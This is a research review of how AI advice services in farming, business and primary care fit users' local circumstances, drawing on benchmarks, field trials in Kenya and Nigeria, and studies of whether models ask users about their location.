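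Advice can also fit a place badly within a rich country. Ten agronomy graduate students reviewed 200 answers by DeepSeek R1 for Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, and judged 57 incorrect. Of the problems they noted, 10.3 per cent involved crops' life cycles or suitability for the region, 10.9 per cent involved advice that ignored money or labour, and 7.3 per cent involved outdated or banned chemicals. Another 13.9 per cent involved recommending fertiliser or pesticide without a soil test. The farmers in Tlaxcala, who had been using far too much urea for their soil, would have needed advice based on such a test.

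Benchmarks for other countries each have their own questions and scoring. *AgriEval* (2025) has nearly 17,000 questions on Chinese agriculture, most of them multiple-choice. *AgriRegion* (Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) has 160 questions, written to test a system that retrieves local extension advice. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) includes 300 open-ended questions on Indian public affairs, and one of its five topics is farming and the government's minimum crop prices. An Indian model, Sarvam-M, scored highest at 60 per cent, but that figure combines farming with constitutional law and history.

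There is even less evidence on livestock in Nigeria. In *Benchmarking LLMs on African livestock knowledge baseline*, a veterinary student reports testing Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 420 questions. The model gave fully correct answers to 43 per cent. It described the White Fulani, Nigeria's most common cattle breed, as a beef breed, although farmers also keep it for milk. When asked how a herder recognises trypanosomiasis, a parasitic disease, before any clinical test, it listed textbook clinical signs instead of the changes in coat, eyes and gait that herders look for. One person's test of one weak model can't show how current assistants perform, but a benchmark based on American extension documents would miss local facts like these.

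Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues point out in *Beyond the model* that results from different places are hard to compare because the data and criteria differ. For a fair comparison, researchers would ask a model about the same problem in several countries, and local agronomists in each would write the reference answers to the same length and standard. Rice pests in Bihar and western Kenya would be a good first test, since Digital Green's experts already know that the right advice differs between the two places.

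## Surveys, field trials and reported harm from services in use

To learn whether people follow AI advice and benefit from it, researchers have surveyed users of farming services in Kenya and Bihar and run experiments with Kenyan business owners and clinics. Agronomists' grades for the answers can't show this.

### Advice that farmers couldn't use

In early 2025, 60 Decibels, a company that surveys the customers of social enterprises, interviewed 800 farmers and 20 extension workers who used the AIEP services, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *From waiting weeks to instant answers*. Farmers ask these services questions by phone, WhatsApp or app. Collis and colleagues give the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who asks in Swahili when to plant because the rains are late. The system looks up the weather forecast and replies aloud in Swahili five to eight seconds later.

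Most farmers liked the services. Their *net promoter score* averaged 60, compared with 26 for other digital farming services in Kenya and 40 for those in Bihar. The score is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending something at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or less.

Among the farmers who had not applied the advice, half blamed a lack of inputs or money. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI farming services give some farmers advice they can't follow, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. If one user in five had not applied the advice, for example, only one user in ten would have given this reason.

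The survey also doesn't show that the services could have done better. A farmer who can't afford fertiliser can't follow even the best advice on using it. The advice is at fault only if the service could have suggested something cheaper, such as using manure or fertilising only the part of the plot that needs it most.

Lack of money is probably a bigger obstacle for smallholders in general than for the farmers in this survey. About 30 per cent of respondents had a degree or other higher qualification, more than is typical of smallholders, and better-educated farmers probably have more to spend. A third of respondents said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so.

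Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether the advice suited the place. 60 Decibels (2025) separately phoned 450 randomly chosen Kenyan users of FarmerChat, one of the five services. In a summary, 60 Decibels reports that it was the first service of its kind for 83 per cent of them, and that 87 per cent saw no good alternative. These farmers had little to compare the answers with. They also see only the harvest they got, not the one different advice would have produced. A farmer in Busia who followed the ministry's maize package might well have recommended it to a neighbour because it nearly doubled the harvest, even though it lost money on average.

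Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that measured a farming chatbot's effect on profits, though such a trial would settle the matter. Even the text-message trials, which had sales records, did not measure harvests. Collis and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that several AIEP partners were preparing studies of the effect on yields and livelihoods. Meanwhile, new services are appearing. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) describes one of them, a voice agent for Indian smallholders.

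### A business mentor on WhatsApp

The nearest thing to such a trial is an experiment with small businesses in Kenya, some of them in farming. Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and two co-authors first reported it in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). They recruited 640 owners and ran the trial from May to November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. A randomly chosen half of the owners could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp. The other half got links to business training guides, which they seem to have ignored. Four in five owners had never used generative AI.

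The team spent months adapting the assistant for Kenya. Its system prompt described the users as Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources. The prompt instructed the model to ask about the location and type of business, then suggest three to five easy steps and avoid costly or high-tech ones. Kenyan entrepreneurs tested the assistant and commented on how practical its replies were. This work should have prevented most wrong default assumptions and the most obvious kinds of impractical advice.

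The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that were doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant than without it, while stronger businesses may have done over 15 per cent better.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they carried out different suggestions. The weaker businesses typically added discounts and advertising. The owner of one stronger business, an internet café, asked the assistant how to keep going during power cuts, started using solar power and opened a small salon next door.

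A milk seller in the weaker group had lost customers after passing on a supplier's price rise. The assistant suggested explaining the increase, adding small free gifts, selling smaller quantities and offering bulk discounts. After the seller tried and failed to sell yoghurt, the assistant suggested making cheese and running workshops on dairy products.

Nothing in these replies is false, and each idea could suit some dairy business in Kenya. But a discount reduces the profit that the seller had raised prices to protect. A Kenyan expert rating the replies would have had little reason to mark the weaker owners' advice lower, since stronger owners received much the same advice. The missing knowledge was probably about the particular business, and it would have been just as hard to supply in Ohio.

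The separate results for weaker and stronger businesses are less certain than a result for the whole group would be, because each uses only part of an already modest sample. The owners also reported their own revenue and profits, so those figures may contain errors. GPT-4 is now old, and a newer model might give better advice, but its users would still have to choose which suggestions to follow.

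### Decision support in Nairobi clinics

The most thorough evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors, see most patients. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. The tool sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model and returns advice.

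Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version. The second, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit in the background and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red light brings up a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge.

Penda adapted its tool to Kenya through the prompt, without training its own model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt for the second version described the diseases common in Kenya, the clinics and their procedures, and summarised local treatment guidelines. Penda then kept adjusting the prompt in response to clinicians' comments, partly to stop the tool from asking for tests that the clinics couldn't do. Some clinicians still wanted more information about locally available drugs and Kenyan guidelines on conditions such as meningitis.

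Penda tested the tool from January to April 2025 by giving it to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, in each of 15 clinics. Independent doctors graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows results from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates were calculated from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

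| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, no AI | Visits with an error, AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The gains are substantial, but the graders saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement, especially in patients' histories, may therefore come from better record-keeping. Pairs of graders agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

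Getting clinicians to act on the advice seems to have mattered a great deal. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent and could have been due to chance. Penda found that clinicians were leaving many red warnings unresolved, so it began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. It also made the tool faster and improved the prompt, so coaching may not explain all of the later gain.

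Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered. The calls gave another reason to be wary of satisfaction scores, since patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9 against 12.3 per cent), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

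### A trial that followed the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested the tool's effect on patients' health more rigorously in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know who had used the tool, then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because a patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

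Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI support and 2.0 per cent without it, but these rates are not directly comparable because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

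The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. But the result makes a large benefit unlikely, at least in clinics like Penda's.

The notes again improved. The Kenyan physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 70 per cent higher with the tool. But clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, treating high blood pressure or referring malnourished children.

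Better plans did not lead to healthier patients, partly because about 98 per cent of patients did well without the tool and Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which left little room for improvement. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The physicians rated 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians had fully followed only 20 per cent and partly followed another 57 per cent.

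Both experiments compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Neither tested the tool without the Kenyan prompt, so they can't show how much adapting the tool to Kenya contributed.

### How often the clinic tool misjudged Kenya

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had also examined the first version of the tool, which had no Kenyan guidelines built in. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 real consultations from July to September 2024 and judged that 99 per cent of the tool's answers agreed with local guidelines. They also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 answers (7.8 per cent), but described only three of these as culturally or contextually inappropriate. Unsuitable medicines (54 cases) and missed diagnoses (37) were much more common.

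The paper nevertheless says that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan primary care, for example because it called for tests that the clinics lacked. The counts don't support this. The doctors may have recorded some unavailable drugs simply as unsuitable medicines, but when asked separately about patients' circumstances and resources, they found problems in only 7 of the 1,469 answers. When asked a looser question, whether the diagnostic reasoning fitted the patient's clinical and social context, they found at least a partial mismatch in 85 answers, about 6 per cent.

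In one clear location error, the model flagged a blood oxygen saturation of 95 per cent as abnormal, although the reviewers considered it normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

Penda staff gave a different impression in interviews about the tool's first version, reported in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026). Some recalled it recommending drugs that were not available in Kenya, or departing from the Kenyan protocol on fluids for dehydration. It had also mistaken a local brand of cough syrup for an antibiotic. Staff still valued the tool and thought it accurate most of the time. A few such mistakes may be easy to remember, and could make clinicians ignore good advice too. In the safety review, clinicians had stuck with a risky plan in 362 cases despite helpful guidance from the tool.

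The clinicians seemed readier to accept bad advice, since 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared at least partly in their final notes. But the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. In such cases, the clinician's own mistake could look like advice taken from the AI. Follow-up found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

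### Two reported losses

Reports of harm from outside such studies usually lack the full conversation. Wang and Suresh, for example, cite a report that accountants had to correct AI guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadians. This is almost certainly a location error, because the same guidance could have been right for an American. If the taxpayers had not mentioned Canada, the AI wrongly assumed US rules and could have avoided the error by asking where they were, but asking would not have helped if they had already said so.

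In the second case, a farmer in China reportedly lost about 25 acres of sesame in August 2026 after following a chatbot's herbicide recipe. Sesame is a broadleaf plant, so many chemicals that kill broadleaf weeds will kill it too, in any country. This looks like a plain agronomic error rather than locally wrong advice. Classifying it as locally wrong would require evidence that the same recipe was safe in another country, perhaps because a product with the same name is weaker there. Without that evidence, including the case would exaggerate the problem.

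Penda's incident reports contain similar cases. During the 2025 rollout that Korom and colleagues studied, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but in three it had failed to suggest a safer option. One of the three involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, a risk that does not depend on the country.

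### What complaints leave out

Even a long list of genuine location errors would not show how often they happen. The number of reported cases is roughly

$$C = N \times e \times h \times t \times r$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $e$ is the share that are wrong for the user's location, and $h$ is the share of wrong answers that cause harm. Of the people harmed, a share $t$ trace the harm to the AI, and a share $r$ of those report it.

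The same number of reported cases can result from error rates that differ by a factor of ten. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers and 1 per cent are wrong for the place. If one in a hundred of those wrong answers causes harm, a tenth of the people harmed realise why, and one in fifty of those people reports it, there will be two reported cases. There will also be two if 10 per cent of the answers are wrong but only one in a thousand of them causes harm, assuming people realise and report at the same rates.

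The last two shares probably also vary between countries. A Canadian with an accountant has someone who can spot a wrong tax rule. A smallholder whose maize fails after bad advice from a chatbot may blame the rain, and may not know whom to tell. Fewer complaints from Kenya than from Canada would therefore be very weak evidence that advice is better in Kenya.

Usage logs supply the missing $N$, the number of times a service was used. Penda's logs show that clinicians used the first version of its AI tool in 56,050 of 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024, and that the monthly share of visits in which they used it rose from 4 to 47 per cent. But the tool's feedback buttons were nearly useless for finding errors. Clinicians rated 31 per cent of the replies and gave 99.5 per cent of those a thumbs up, while Kenyan doctors who read a sample of replies from the same period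 found potentially harmful advice in 7.8 per cent.

Researchers can also use logs to check whether a sample resembles ordinary use. The safety review covered only the "comprehensive" type of reply, which made up 15 per cent of uses. Clinicians chose a one-paragraph summary far more often, at 61 per cent. A short summary has less room for both harmful suggestions and warnings, so its error rate could be higher or lower than 7.8 per cent.

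A company with a general chatbot could do the same for a whole country. It could draw a random sample of Kenyan users' questions, count how many made the location clear, and pay local experts to check the replies. The sample needn't be huge, since Agweyu and colleagues calculated that about 1,500 consultations were enough to measure an error rate of 2 per cent to within 1 percentage point. The company could also search for follow-up messages such as "I'm in Canada". This would give a minimum count of replies that assumed the wrong country, because users who don't notice the mistake won't correct it.

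Conversations usually end before the user acts on the advice, so even complete logs would rarely record what happened next. Penda's researchers could phone patients within two weeks, but a farming service would have to wait until after the harvest to call farmers.

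## Studies of asking users about their circumstances

Two research teams in northern Nigeria tested tools that collect facts about a farmer's field before recommending fertiliser, and waited for the harvest to see the results. Neither tool is a chatbot, but a chatbot has much the same task when it needs to find out where its users are and what they can afford.

### Twenty questions about a rice field

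RiceAdvice is a phone app from AfricaRice, a research centre for rice farming in Africa. An extension agent usually runs it with the farmer. According to AfricaRice's *RiceAdvice*, a policy brief from 2021, the farmer answers about 20 questions on topics such as location, season, water supply, usual yield, and which fertilisers are available and at what price. The farmer and the agent then agree on a target yield, typically about a tonne per hectare above the usual one, taking into account how much the farmer can spend. The app uses the answers and the target to work out, without an internet connection, which fertilisers to apply, when and how much.

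AfricaRice's *RiceAdvice* (2022), a later brief, includes a sample plan for a one-hectare field in Kano State with a target yield of 6.5 tonnes. The plan is to apply 252 kg of a compound fertiliser at transplanting, 92 kg of urea in mid-July and another 108 kg at the end of the month. A chatbot could recommend the same products in the same order to any rice grower, but it would be guessing the amounts and dates without the farmer's answers.

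Setting the target by the farmer's budget also guards against advice the farmer cannot follow. An agronomist who starts from the highest possible yield may recommend more fertiliser than the farmer can buy, and the farmer then has to decide what to leave out.

*One size fits all?* (Arouna, Michler and colleagues, 2020) compared the app's advice with the government's standard recommendation. The trial covered 700 households in 35 villages in Kano in 2016 and 2017. Extension agents visited every farm two to four times a season. They gave the standard recommendation in 17 randomly chosen villages, a RiceAdvice plan in 13, and a plan with all the fertiliser it called for in five.

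The second tool, Nutrient Expert, does a similar job for maize. In *Digital Extension, Price Risk, and Farm Performance*, Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues tested it with 792 households in 99 villages. A third of the villages got the standard recommendation, and a third got plot-specific plans with an estimate of the profit at current maize prices. The final third got the same kind of plans and estimate, along with information on how much the profit could vary, based on nine years of prices.

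| Trial and group | Rise in yield per hectare | Rise in profit per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| RiceAdvice, plan only | 0.25 tonnes (7%) | $120 (10%) |
| RiceAdvice, plan and free fertiliser | 0.73 tonnes (20%) | $275 (23%) |
| Nutrient Expert, plan only, after two years | 0.19 tonnes (9%) | $24 (5%), could be chance |
| Nutrient Expert, plan and price range, after two years | 0.37 tonnes (17%) | $69 (14%) |

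Rice farmers who got only the plan used about as much fertiliser in total as those who got the standard advice. Some used more than before and others less, and they applied the compound fertiliser earlier. So the farmers could follow at least part of the advice with the money they had. Free fertiliser nearly tripled the gain in yield, and the profit figure counts that fertiliser at full cost. This result comes from only five villages, and AfricaRice took part in the trial of its own app. AfricaRice's web page *RiceVideos* gives the gain from using the app as 0.5 to 1 tonne per hectare, two to four times what the trial found for the plan alone.

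Asking users about their circumstances may not explain all of the benefit, as the maize trial shows. *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* (Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first-year plans recommended an average of 235 to 242 kg of nutrients per hectare, close to the standard recommendation of 240 kg. Individual plans differed a lot, but the farmers had been using less than 100 kg, so for most of them either recommendation meant buying far more fertilizer.

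The larger change was in how farmers applied their fertiliser. Before the trial, 29 per cent followed at least three of four recommended practices, such as splitting the nitrogen into several doses. After two years, the plans had raised this share by 22 percentage points, or by 34 points when combined with the price information. But the advice on these practices was the same for every plot, and the comparison farmers didn't get it, so the trial can't separate the benefit of knowing about the plot from that of good general advice. In Tlaxcala, where both groups got careful advice, plot-specific recommendations did no detectably better than those based on local averages.

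Money limited the effect here too. Only households in the wealthier half increased their fertiliser use. Oyinbo and colleagues also cite a Tanzanian trial in which recommendations based on soil tests raised fertiliser use and yields only when farmers got a subsidy as well.

### How context changes the verdict on an answer

A chatbot can ask about whatever a particular answer depends on, because it isn't limited to a fixed list of questions. *Contextualized Evaluations* tested how much such details matter when people judge answers. Three models agreed that 1,881 of 3,580 queries from standard test sets needed more context. For each of these, a model wrote roughly nine follow-up questions with possible replies. One follow-up question for "Is coffee good for you?" was whether the user has high blood pressure.

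Human raters compared answers from pairs of models on 100 of the queries. When neither the models nor the raters had any context, the raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 to 40 per cent. When both had the follow-up questions and replies, they preferred GPT-4o by 53 to 33 per cent. Agreement between raters was also 3 to 9 percentage points higher when they knew the context, although for most pairs of models the difference could have been due to chance.

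A model that gives better answers for users in general may therefore give worse ones for a particular user. The reversal is based on fewer than 100 queries, so its size is uncertain. The context was also invented, so no user had to answer nine questions to supply it.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) estimated in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* that between 16 per cent and over half of the questions in several widely used tests are underspecified. When they rewrote such questions to include the missing detail, models consistently did better. They treat this gain as an upper bound. To achieve it in a conversation, a chatbot would have to notice what was missing, ask for it clearly and get a correct reply.

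### How often models ask

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of all three steps. It turned medical exam questions into consultations. One model played the doctor's assistant and started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Another model played the patient and had the full record. At each turn, the assistant could ask a question or choose a final answer from the exam question's options.

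The models never asked questions unless they were told they could. When Li and colleagues gave them the choice, accuracy was 11.3 per cent lower than when they answered immediately from the same few facts, apparently because they were bad at judging when they had enough information. Li and colleagues then had the models explain how confident they were before each decision, and repeated this several times to get a more stable rating. Accuracy rose by 22.3 per cent, but it was still 10.3 per cent lower than when the models had the full record from the start.

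These models are now old. The simulated patient could also look up any fact in its record, whereas a real patient may have forgotten when the fever started.

Later tests measured whether models ask for clarification without being invited to. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. One question was when the television programme *MasterChef Junior* started in 2018, which depends on the country. The models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous, so that figure overstates how well they understood the problem.

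The models asked questions even less often when they were given relevant documents. A service that retrieves local documents could therefore give advice for the wrong place with more confidence. If a search for maize planting dates returns a guide for Iowa, the model can answer from that guide and is less likely to ask where the farmer lives.

The most recent figures are higher. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with the subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?". The models asked for the missing information, or occasionally refused to answer, in response to 33.7 per cent of the incomplete questions. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the complete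 questions.

The two studies tested different kinds of missing information, so their figures of 5 and 34 per cent don't establish a rise. "This chief" obviously refers to someone the user hasn't named, but "When is the tax deadline?" looks like a complete question to anyone who assumes a country. Models may well ask less often about a missing location than about a missing chief. Sadi and colleagues' system prompt also called for accurate, concise answers, which may have discouraged questions.

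Some models also ask poor questions. *LexPilot* (2026) required models to ask a clarifying question in test consultations on Chinese civil law. In 26 per cent of consultations, even the best model, Claude Opus 5, failed in two attempts to ask a relevant question that the client could answer. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of AI agents on long tasks with missing instructions, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31 per cent. A common fault was packing several questions into one.

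Location is often only one of the missing facts. *Thomson* (2026) describes a test case in which a goat injured two farmhands. The description leaves out which state's law applies and who owns the goat. An assistant that asked only for the state could still give advice to the wrong person. HealthBench's context-seeking theme covers similar gaps in medical conversations.

These tests show that current models often don't ask users about their circumstances and that the missing facts matter. But none of the tests followed real users who told a chatbot their country and then acted on the reply, and the benefit of asking about location in ordinary use has not been measured.

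### Answering without asking

A model can also answer at once and state its assumption, for example by starting with "If you are filing in the United States". This adds a few seconds of reading. But in the study by Sadi and colleagues, only 5.7 per cent of answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Most wrong answers also lacked hedges such as "I think" or "might", so users had little warning.

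Stating an assumption prevents harm but may not help the user. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of answers to people looking for information, includes a check for American defaults. An answer fails if it presents American agencies or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere, but the same answer passes if it says that they apply only in the United States. A Kenyan who reads the passing answer knows to ignore it, but has to ask again to find out what applies in Kenya.

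*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) suggests a useful compromise. Its example assistant explains the general steps for filing a case but withholds the deadline until it knows the jurisdiction and the event from which the deadline is counted. The user gets some help immediately and can easily see why it's worth answering the assistant's question.

A short answer covering several places works well for emergency numbers when the user's language, such as Korean or German, is spoken in only a few countries. It works badly for fertiliser doses in English, because the list would be very long and would still miss differences within a country. A farmer on a voice call would also have to listen to the whole list to find the right entry.

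### Profiles and location data

A service can store users' answers to avoid asking the same questions again. A farmer's district and plot size rarely change, but the money available for fertiliser changes from season to season, so a stored profile is a better guide to where farmers are than to what they can currently afford.

When a user's profile is incomplete, a model can fill the gap with a wrong default. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested models on financial questions whose answers depended on a missing fact, such as where a person was resident for tax. When the researchers removed the residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in "resident" in all 15 runs in which it read the profile. When the profile contained the deciding fact and the set-up required it, the model answered correctly every time. A required field in a form is therefore useful if the information is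 available, but if it isn't, a model may invent an answer to complete the form.

Services can also give the model a location from the user's device or account, so the user doesn't have to type it. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* measured how often models given a location mention it in reply to requests that have nothing to do with place. The researchers gave five models 100 such open-ended requests and repeated each for 193 countries. They put the country in a short user profile before the request, in the system prompt, or in both.

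Without a location, the models mentioned the country in at most 0.04 per cent of replies. When the user's profile included the country, the rate ranged from 9 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 22 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. When the system prompt included it, the rate ranged from 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 22 per cent for Llama. When both included it, Llama's rate reached 32 per cent. In one reply to a request for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B described time as a tide in Kiribati because the profile listed Kiribati as the user's home.

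When a blank profile gave the user's location as "Unknown", Llama mentioned the location in up to 2.9 per cent of replies, sometimes treating it as a real place with local residents. Developers who add an "unknown" option to stop models from inventing a user's residency may therefore introduce this different, though rarer, mistake.

These rates probably overstate the problem for an advice service. The system prompt in the experiment told models to avoid being generic, which could encourage local references. Many of the requests were creative, and a user in Sydney may be happy to get a film plot set there. The researchers didn't test whether the location made any advice worse. But Wong's headache case suggests that a location can also change advice without appearing in the text, and a search for place names would miss that change.

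A user's device may also be somewhere other than the place they are asking about. A Canadian on holiday in Florida who asks about income tax usually needs Canadian rules, and a Kenyan working in Qatar may be asking about a plot of land in Kenya. If either asked for the nearest clinic, the device's location would be the right one to use. A service could use that location as a first guess and show it in the answer so that the user can correct it.

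### What a question costs

Users can type the name of their country in a few seconds, but a fixed questionnaire takes much longer, especially by voice. If each question and reply took 15 seconds, RiceAdvice's 20 questions would add five minutes to a phone call before the farmer heard any advice. Some callers would hang up, and those who pay for the call would have to pay for the extra time.

People can't always answer questions about their circumstances. In the Nutrient Expert trial, farmers described past harvests and fertiliser use, but extension agents examined the colour and texture of the soil and measured the plots by GPS. A chatbot that asked farmers for their soil type would get many guesses. It could ask what the soil looks like when wet, or request a photo, but the answer would still be less reliable than an agent's inspection. Many farmers also don't own the smartphone needed to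 run RiceAdvice themselves, according to AfricaRice.

Legal questions raise the same difficulty. A delivery driver may not know whether the law treats them as an employee, and that may be what they want to find out. The assistant would do better to ask who sets their hours and who owns the van than to ask for their legal status.

Other users know the answer but have good reason not to give it. A migrant whose permit has expired may not want a company to store that fact, and a woman who shares her phone may not want a record of a question about contraception. An assistant can reduce the risk by asking only for the detail it needs to answer. Many tax questions require only the country, while advice on a planting date may require the district. If a sensitive question has only two possible answers, the assistant can explain both cases without asking.

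### When to ask

Whether a question is worth its cost depends on how likely the default is to be wrong and how much harm it would do. Let $p$ be the chance that the model would answer for the wrong place, and $L$ the average loss to a user who gets such an answer. Let $f$ be the fraction of that loss that a question would prevent, and $c$ the cost of the question to each user in time and annoyance. The assistant should ask if

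$$p \times f \times L > c$$

The fraction $f$ is less than one because some users won't reply and the model may lack the right local facts even after a user gives their location.

In an example with illustrative numbers, a farmer asks how much fertiliser to use, and the model has a 10 per cent chance of assuming the wrong country. A wrong answer costs the farmer $10 on average, allowing for the many farmers who would ignore it. Asking which country the farmer is in would prevent half of that loss and take 10 cents' worth of the farmer's time. The average saving would be 0.10 × 0.5 × $10, or 50 cents, so the question would be worth asking. It would remain so unless the chance of assuming the wrong country was below 2 per cent.

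The main alternative to asking is to state the assumption. Suppose this costs almost nothing but prevents only a quarter of the loss, because some farmers overlook it. It saves 25 cents, which is less than the 40 cents that asking saves after its cost. If a wrong answer cost only $2, however, the 10 cents saved by asking would only cover its cost, while stating the assumption would still save 5 cents. The assistant should then state the assumption and answer without asking.

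The rule also explains why services should ask different questions. A service that works only in Kenya hardly needs to ask which country the user is in, but it may need to ask which county. A general chatbot can skip asking for the country if the user has already mentioned a price in shillings and a Kenyan town, because $p$ is then small. If the model has almost no information about farming in the user's district, $f$ is small too, and asking for the district mostly wastes the user's time.

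Each further question is worth asking only if it prevents some additional loss. At 10 cents each, RiceAdvice's 20 questions would cost a farmer $2. Its plans raised profit by about $120 per hectare compared with standard advice, so the farmer's gain would easily exceed that cost. This estimate leaves out the wages of the agent who asks the questions.

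## Studies of supplying and checking local facts

Even when a user is identified as a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, an assistant needs correct facts about growing beans there. The AIEP farming services in Kenya and Bihar supply these facts by fetching documents and live data for the model to base its answers on.

### One question, step by step

Collis and colleagues describe what happens when this farmer phones and asks in Swahili when to plant:

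1. A speech-recognition model turns the recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model turns the text into English, because the rest of the system works mostly in English.
3. A classifier labels the question as one about beans that needs weather data, and the system requests a forecast from an outside provider.
4. The language model gets the question and the forecast, and finds Kenyan planting advice and calendars for beans in the service's document collection.
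5. The model writes an answer that fits the forecast.
6. The translation model turns the answer into Swahili, and another model reads it aloud.

Some errors occur before the system looks anything up. Hindi speakers may pronounce the English word "mushroom" as "mushraum". One system transcribed this as the similar-sounding *machchharon* and translated it as "mosquitoes", so the search found nothing relevant. Translation models have also translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy rice as "money". A farmer who asks about mushrooms will notice an answer about mosquitoes, but might not notice if the system confused two bean pests.

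The chain contains about eight operations. If each worked 97 per cent of the time and failures were independent, only about 78 per cent of calls would finish without an error. The risk is higher in languages with less digital text. For Gikuyu, a major language of central Kenya, one team recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and trained the best speech-recognition model then available. Results were much worse when the team added translation, possibly because Gikuyu has no standard spelling and the translation models were sensitive to small differences in accent marks.

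The later steps can introduce errors about the place itself. Embu County runs from the slopes of Mount Kenya down to dry lowlands, so a single planting calendar for the county may not suit both. The forecast can also be wrong, as Kenya's official one was in February 2026.

This design records which documents and data the model used, so staff can trace a bad answer to its source. But Collis and colleagues did not measure how much the forecasts, soil maps or documents improved the answers.

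### A search that prefers nearby documents

Fanuel and colleagues built AgriRegion to try to stop a model from answering with another region's advice. The system covers only the American state of North Carolina. Its collection of more than 70,000 documents includes publications from the state's extension service, but also research papers and four international textbooks.

AgriRegion ranks each passage by the score

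$$S = (1-\alpha)\,M + \alpha\,\frac{1}{1+d}$$

Here $M$ measures how close the passage is in meaning to the question, $d$ is the scaled distance between the user and the place the document is about, and $\alpha$ sets how much distance counts. Fanuel and colleagues give 0.5 as an example value for $\alpha$.

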